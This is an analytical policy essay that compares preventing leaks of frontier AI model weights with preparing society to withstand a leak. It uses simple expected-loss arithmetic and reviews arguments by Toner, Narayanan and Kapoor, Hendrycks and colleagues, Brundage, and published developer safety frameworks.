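Reducing the chance of a leak and preparing for one each become less valuable once the other is done, because less expected damage remains to prevent. Halving the chance of a leak reduces expected damage by 20 if nobody has prepared, but by only 10 if preparation has already halved the damage a leak would do. Preparation likewise reduces expected damage by 20 at the higher leak risk and by 10 at the lower one.

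Combining denial and preparation can be better than choosing one, because costs usually rise as a defender pushes further in one direction. An isolated network with armed guards, for example, costs far more than multifactor login. Suppose that the first halving of *p* costs 5, in the same units as the damage, and the second costs 12. Preparation that brings *r* to 0.5 also costs 5. The first halving saves 20, so it is worth doing. A second halving would save another 10 at a cost of 12, while preparation would save the same 10 for 5. The defender should therefore halve *p* once and then spend on preparation.

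A defender must rely almost entirely on denial when preparation can hardly help. If the best achievable *r* is 0.05, preparation reduces the loss only from 40 to 38. If *r* can reach 0.9, preparation reduces the loss to 4, and halving *p* after that saves only 2. A software company that repairs its products quickly is probably closer to the second case. A new pathogen is closer to the first, at least until governments have built physical defences, which takes years.

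One leaked model can create both dangers. Suppose it could do 50 units of damage through software attacks and 50 through a pathogen, and that preparation removes 70 per cent of the software damage but 10 per cent of the pathogen damage. At *p* = 0.4, the expected loss is 6 from software and 18 from the pathogen. Halving *p* reduces the total expected loss by 12, of which 9 is from the pathogen. Denial works against every danger the model poses, including any that nobody has thought of, while much preparation helps with only one kind of attack. This is a strong reason to guard a model whose abilities are broad and poorly understood.

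Some people would reject this whole exercise because nobody knows *p* or *D*. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. A car insurer can count past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds exactly, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The damage is just as hard to estimate. They are right that both values are unknown, but some conclusions hold without precise values. Halving either *p* or the unprotected share, 1 − *r*, halves the loss, however large *D* is. A defender can also work out how likely a leak must be for a measure to be worthwhile. With *D* at 100, preparation that costs 2 and removes half the damage is worthwhile if *p* is above 4 per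 cent. If *D* is only 20, *p* must be above 20 per cent. People who disagree about the exact value of *p* may still agree on whether it is above such a threshold.

### Preparation has to finish before the leak

Repairing a country's hospital networks or building vaccine factories takes years, but the formula treats *r* as though a defender could choose it on the day of the leak. Suppose a programme takes three years, has no effect until it is complete, and then removes half the damage from any later leak. The table shows how much damage it prevents over ten years if a leak would otherwise do 100 units.

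| Total leak rate per year | Chance of a leak before the programme is complete | Expected damage it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 10.8 |
| 20% | 45% | 20.7 |
| 10% | 26% | 18.6 |
| 5% | 14% | 12.7 |

When leaks are very likely, most come too early for the preparation programme to help. Reducing the leak rate from 50 to 20 per cent nearly doubles what preparation achieves, so at these rates denial makes preparation more valuable, contrary to the simple formula. Better security starts to reduce the value of preparing only once leaks are fairly rare.

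Delay also raises the risk that a leak comes before defences are ready. At a leak rate of 10 per cent a year, a government that starts a three-year programme today has a 26 per cent chance of a leak before it finishes. If it waits two years to start, the chance is 39 per cent. If it waits for the leak itself, attackers have three years to exploit unprepared targets. To be ready in time, a defender has to start each measure at least as far ahead of the leak as the measure takes to complete. Since nobody knows when a leak will come, the defender has to begin the slowest measures first. This example slightly overstates the risk, because a half-finished programme still protects the hospitals it has reached.

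### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner builds a strategy around this problem of timing. She accepts that AI may soon make it much easier for terrorists to attack power grids or release a pathogen, and that one such attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to indefinitely prevent the spread of models that could help them.

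Toner's reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability keeps falling. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

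Her argument fits the formula if *p* covers every way that attackers could get the capability. Suppose that over ten years there is a 40 per cent chance of a leak and, independently, a 90 per cent chance that somebody publishes an equivalent model. Attackers then have a 94 per cent chance of getting the capability. Halving the risk of a leak only reduces this to 92 per cent, while preparation that halves the damage helps however they got it. A leak is the main route during the first few months, before anybody else has an equivalent, so halving its probability nearly halves the whole risk in that period.

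Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can train the staff of water and power companies, screen orders for synthetic DNA or plan for recovery after a large cyberattack. A leak shortens the buffer, and if thieves publish the weights on the day of release, it disappears. Guarding weights therefore has a place in her strategy, even though she opposes long-term nonproliferation.

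The buffer is short. The British government's testers put the lag for cyberattacks at four to seven months, and a three-year programme would take five to nine times as long. Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. Developers can hold back open-weight equivalents of new frontier models, as they mostly do already, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities before they arrive. Some companies run trials of how much their models help people with tasks related to making biological weapons. OpenAI had warned that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had begun. A reliable two-year warning would add far more time than holding back an open-weight model for another few months.

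Toner doesn't claim this will necessarily work. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or the necessary repairs might prove too hard. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer because attackers would already have the weights. There is some reason to take this seriously, since giving OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex a larger token budget more than tripled the length of the hacking tasks it could complete.

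### Does denial make its own failure worse?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim than Toner does. They think most nonproliferation measures, such as licences for powerful models and bans on open weights, increase the danger in the long run. They recommend resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks, including a leak of weights, and keep working. A society that counts on nobody having the model is brittle, because all its protection depends on one thing not going wrong. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare nonproliferation to a dam and expect more damage when it breaks.

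In the formula, lowering *p* can increase the expected loss only if something else changes too. The dam comparison works only if denial also reduces *r*, by making people neglect their other defences. Suppose that a country would have prepared to *r* = 0.5 without denial. If it halves *p* from 0.4 to 0.2 but cancels all its preparation because it feels safe, the expected loss stays at 20. If it cut *p* by less and still cancelled its preparation, the expected loss would rise.

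Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect *r* to fall. Nonproliferation draws attention away from the places that attackers would strike. It restricts the closest study of frontier models to the few companies that own them, so fewer people can do safety research. It also concentrates the market, and if thousands of products rely on the same model, one flaw affects them all. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran it.

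But Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of why governments neglect resilience suggests that denial isn't the main cause. They point out that an American president can act almost alone to restrict AI companies, and that doing so feels fair because the burden falls mostly on the companies that create the risk. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of accumulated procedure have made the federal government bad at all of this. If they are right, a government that abandoned denial might still not repair hospital computers.

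The restricted release of Mythos Preview also shows that denial and preparation can go together. Repairs fell far behind discoveries, but defenders would have had no head start if Anthropic had published the weights in April. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They disagree with Toner less than the essays' titles suggest.

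A deeper disagreement is about how high *r* can go. Narayanan and Kapoor think that tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, and that ordinary precautions against bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. They cite automated testing programs, which for years have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. These programs are free to everyone, including attackers, and have become standard tools of defence.

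*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, takes the opposite view of both dangers. They think that technologies which favour defence should spread widely, but that potentially catastrophic ones which favour attack should not. They put AI for making pathogens or attacking infrastructure in the second group. They contrast Google's Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates, with a power station, which may run for years on outdated software because it can't stop for repairs, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version.

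The two sides are partly describing different targets. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They admit that the early internet had a bad period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Both accounts are consistent with *r* being high for a browser and low for a water plant, so a government might get more from helping the water plant than from giving another software company a better model.

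The case for resilience is also weaker if organisations adopt AI slowly, as its proponents Narayanan and Kapoor argue. They say organisations first have to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators, and they note that an attacker can skip most of this. Defenders usually can't, so if organisations are that slow, *r* will rise slowly too, and denial will have to hold for longer. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. Fast adoption would help hospitals and power companies defend themselves, but attackers' capabilities would probably improve faster too.

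### Which thieves should denial keep out?

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on denial to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who would release weights on principle, but not to stop the most capable states. They consider security against a rival superpower implausible. It could take years of intense effort and would mean removing many of the people who build the models. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Dismissing them would send much of that talent abroad.

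The wider strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues also uses deterrence against rival states. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that tried to gain complete dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres, and that expectation would hold it back. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the strategy aims to keep them from gaining the ability to make weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that a public release of weights that could help make such weapons may be a far greater threat than theft by a superpower.

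Suppose a rival state has a 30 per cent chance of secretly stealing a model and would do 20 units of damage with it. Suppose also that an insider or a hacker has a 10 per cent chance of making the weights public, which would do 100 units. The expected losses are 6 and 10, so the company should worry more about the public leak, even though it is less likely. But if one state theft in five eventually leads to a public leak, the expected loss from state theft rises from 6 to 12. The argument for tolerating state theft then depends heavily on how well the state guards its copy.

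Theft by a state may also be easier to prevent than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, if developers concentrate on the weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage responds to people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from leading states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their reasons seriously. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and an attacker with that much money needs to succeed only once. The leading companies were at most a few months apart when he wrote, so none could accept a measure that halved its pace of research.

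Brundage proposes protecting less and focusing on the weights. Research ideas are hard to keep secret because an employee can remember one and explain it in a sentence. The weights are huge, and almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. A data centre could therefore let ordinary questions and answers through while blocking anything that looks like a copy of the file. Brundage cites the master keys that let browsers check they have reached a genuine website as evidence that security can coexist with heavy use. A stolen master key could be worth billions of dollars, yet companies routinely protect such keys while billions of people rely on them. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a key is a short number in a specially built device, while frontier weights have to run on many chips all day.

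Brundage also suggests the useful target of making theft of the weights cost much more than training an equivalent model. This target becomes easier to meet as a model ages, because training gets cheaper. At the rate Ord estimates, a model that costs $400 million to train today would cost about $6 million in three years. A state with its own AI industry would then have no reason to launch an expensive operation to steal it. A criminal group that can't train models might still want the file, but it is also easier to keep out. The company would therefore need its most demanding security for a few years per model, and could then use it to protect a newer one.

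He thinks governments should pay for some of this work, because one company's improvements can help the others. He prioritizes better confidential computing and free, well-documented software that lets employees work with a model but not copy it. Even if today's models aren't worth such protection, some later ones will be, and the technology has to exist by then. Shared research makes it cheaper for every developer, including the least careful one, to reduce *p* in the formula.

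Hendrycks and colleagues add some measures that would still help after a theft. One is to make advanced chips report their location and stop working without regular authorisation, so that a terrorist with stolen weights would struggle to run them. Toner replies that chip controls can't stop somebody from putting eight GPUs in a basement, though they may limit who can assemble enormous clusters. Her objection is decisive for attacks that need only one copy of the model, but chip controls could still hinder attacks that need thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not this is true. A state might then hesitate to use a stolen model for sensitive work, but a terrorist who wants laboratory advice would have less to fear from a backdoor.

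### What irreversibility adds

The formula compares averages and leaves out a further reason to be careful with irreversible steps. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the decision to develop a natural area. Building now destroys the wilderness for good, while an owner who waits may learn how valuable it is and can still build later. Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting has a value of its own, now called option value, which a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits misses.

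A developer deciding whether to publish its weights faces a similar choice. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and a year of testing would show whether it is. Publishing brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 50 if it isn't.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if the model is safe (the delay reduces the benefit to 9) | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
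| Publish now, if a recall were possible after a year (a dangerous model then costs only 5) | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but the expected value of waiting is twice as high. If the copies could be recalled, publishing now would be the best choice, so the only reason to wait is that they can't be.

Option value therefore favours keeping weights closed while tests continue and giving copies to as few partners as possible, but it doesn't favour delaying preparations. A government that buys masks for an attack that never comes wastes a known amount of money, but one that postpones a three-year programme can't get the lost years back. The argument for delaying release also weakens when competitors publish similar models every few months, because the developer then gives up some of the benefit of release for little protection.

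Laws can be hard to reverse as well. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on what companies may publish would permanently expand government power, with each new technology bringing demands for more. The American government placed similar restrictions on exports of encryption software, and courts and later administrations eventually lifted most of them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a similar dilemma in its introduction to *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock. On this reasoning, a six-month delay before release that lapses unless renewed is better than an open-ended ban, because it lets the government keep the weights closed while leaving it free to change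 the law.

### Does planning for failure weaken security?

A plan for the aftermath of a leak could make a leak more likely. Executives who hear that hospitals and software makers are prepared for one may find it harder to justify paying for guards and isolated networks. People who already think strong security is hopeless would have another argument for spending less on it.

Raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 reduces the expected loss from 40 to 20, and complacency would have to double the chance of a leak, from 0.4 to 0.8, to cancel that benefit. That seems unlikely, partly because the people who guard the weights are not the people who prepare for a leak. A company also has commercial reasons to guard its weights, which a hospital's new backup system doesn't change. The risk is greater within a single government budget, where a minister may treat one programme as a reason to cut the other.

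Planning to outmatch attackers gives developers another reason for good security, because the defender's stronger model can also be stolen. Suppose that preparation removes half the damage from a leaked model if only defenders have a newer one, but only a fifth if attackers have the newer one too. A breach that exposes one model may well expose both, since the same company often holds them. If half of all leaks include the newer model, the average *r* is 0.35, and the expected loss at *p* = 0.4 rises from 20 to 26. A defender who relies on outmatching therefore still needs denial, at least for its best model. Repairs that users have already installed and masks already in a warehouse don't have this weakness, which is a reason not to spend the whole preparation budget on AI.

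### What companies and governments have planned for

Most leading developers have published frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines thresholds at which a model could help cause severe harm, and recommends a level of security for the weights at each. The risks it covers include harm by people using stolen models. But under the framework, Google may also go ahead without the recommended level if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that publishing the weights would do more good than harm.

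Matching competitors' security is reasonable for a single company, since extra security achieves less while a rival guards a similar model badly. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. But if every company matches its competitors, the least careful one can set the standard for all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across companies. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version's stricter security standard an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

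Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft of their weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. In principle, a developer could meet this test through preparation as well as security, by showing that society could withstand the stolen model. But the measures Anthropic lists aim to keep attackers away from the model's abilities. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, it recommends security at roughly SL4.

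These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following all of them alone. In its earlier policy, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also has plans it expects to achieve whatever other companies do. These include ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, though the company describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. For new biological and chemical weapons, it plans to identify the most worrying threats and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them early. That work would raise *r* if governments acted on it, no matter how attackers had got the model.

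In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. In May, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. A licence requirement can stop companies from placing copies in badly protected foreign data centres, which reduces the number of places a thief can attack, but a thief who gets the weights will ignore it.

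These provisions concern how to prevent a leak or judge the risk beforehand, except for Anthropic's plan to advise policymakers on biological and chemical threats. None of them sets out what a company or government would do the day after a leak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers twelve companies, using versions older than the current Google and Anthropic documents, and scores every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will accept. Without a stated limit on probability and severity, an outsider can't tell whether a company expects its safeguards to prevent a leak or expects society to be prepared to cope if they fail. Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but only for commitments the framework contains.

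Developers could plan for a leak using the same form as their existing commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built its original policy on conditional promises. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft. A developer could likewise promise that if the weights leave its control, it will tell named government agencies within a day, hand over its test results so that defenders know what the model can do, and give the maintainers of critical software priority access to its strongest remaining model. Companies and agencies could agree on most of this in advance with little effort. If they waited until after a leak, they would be negotiating while attackers were already using the model.
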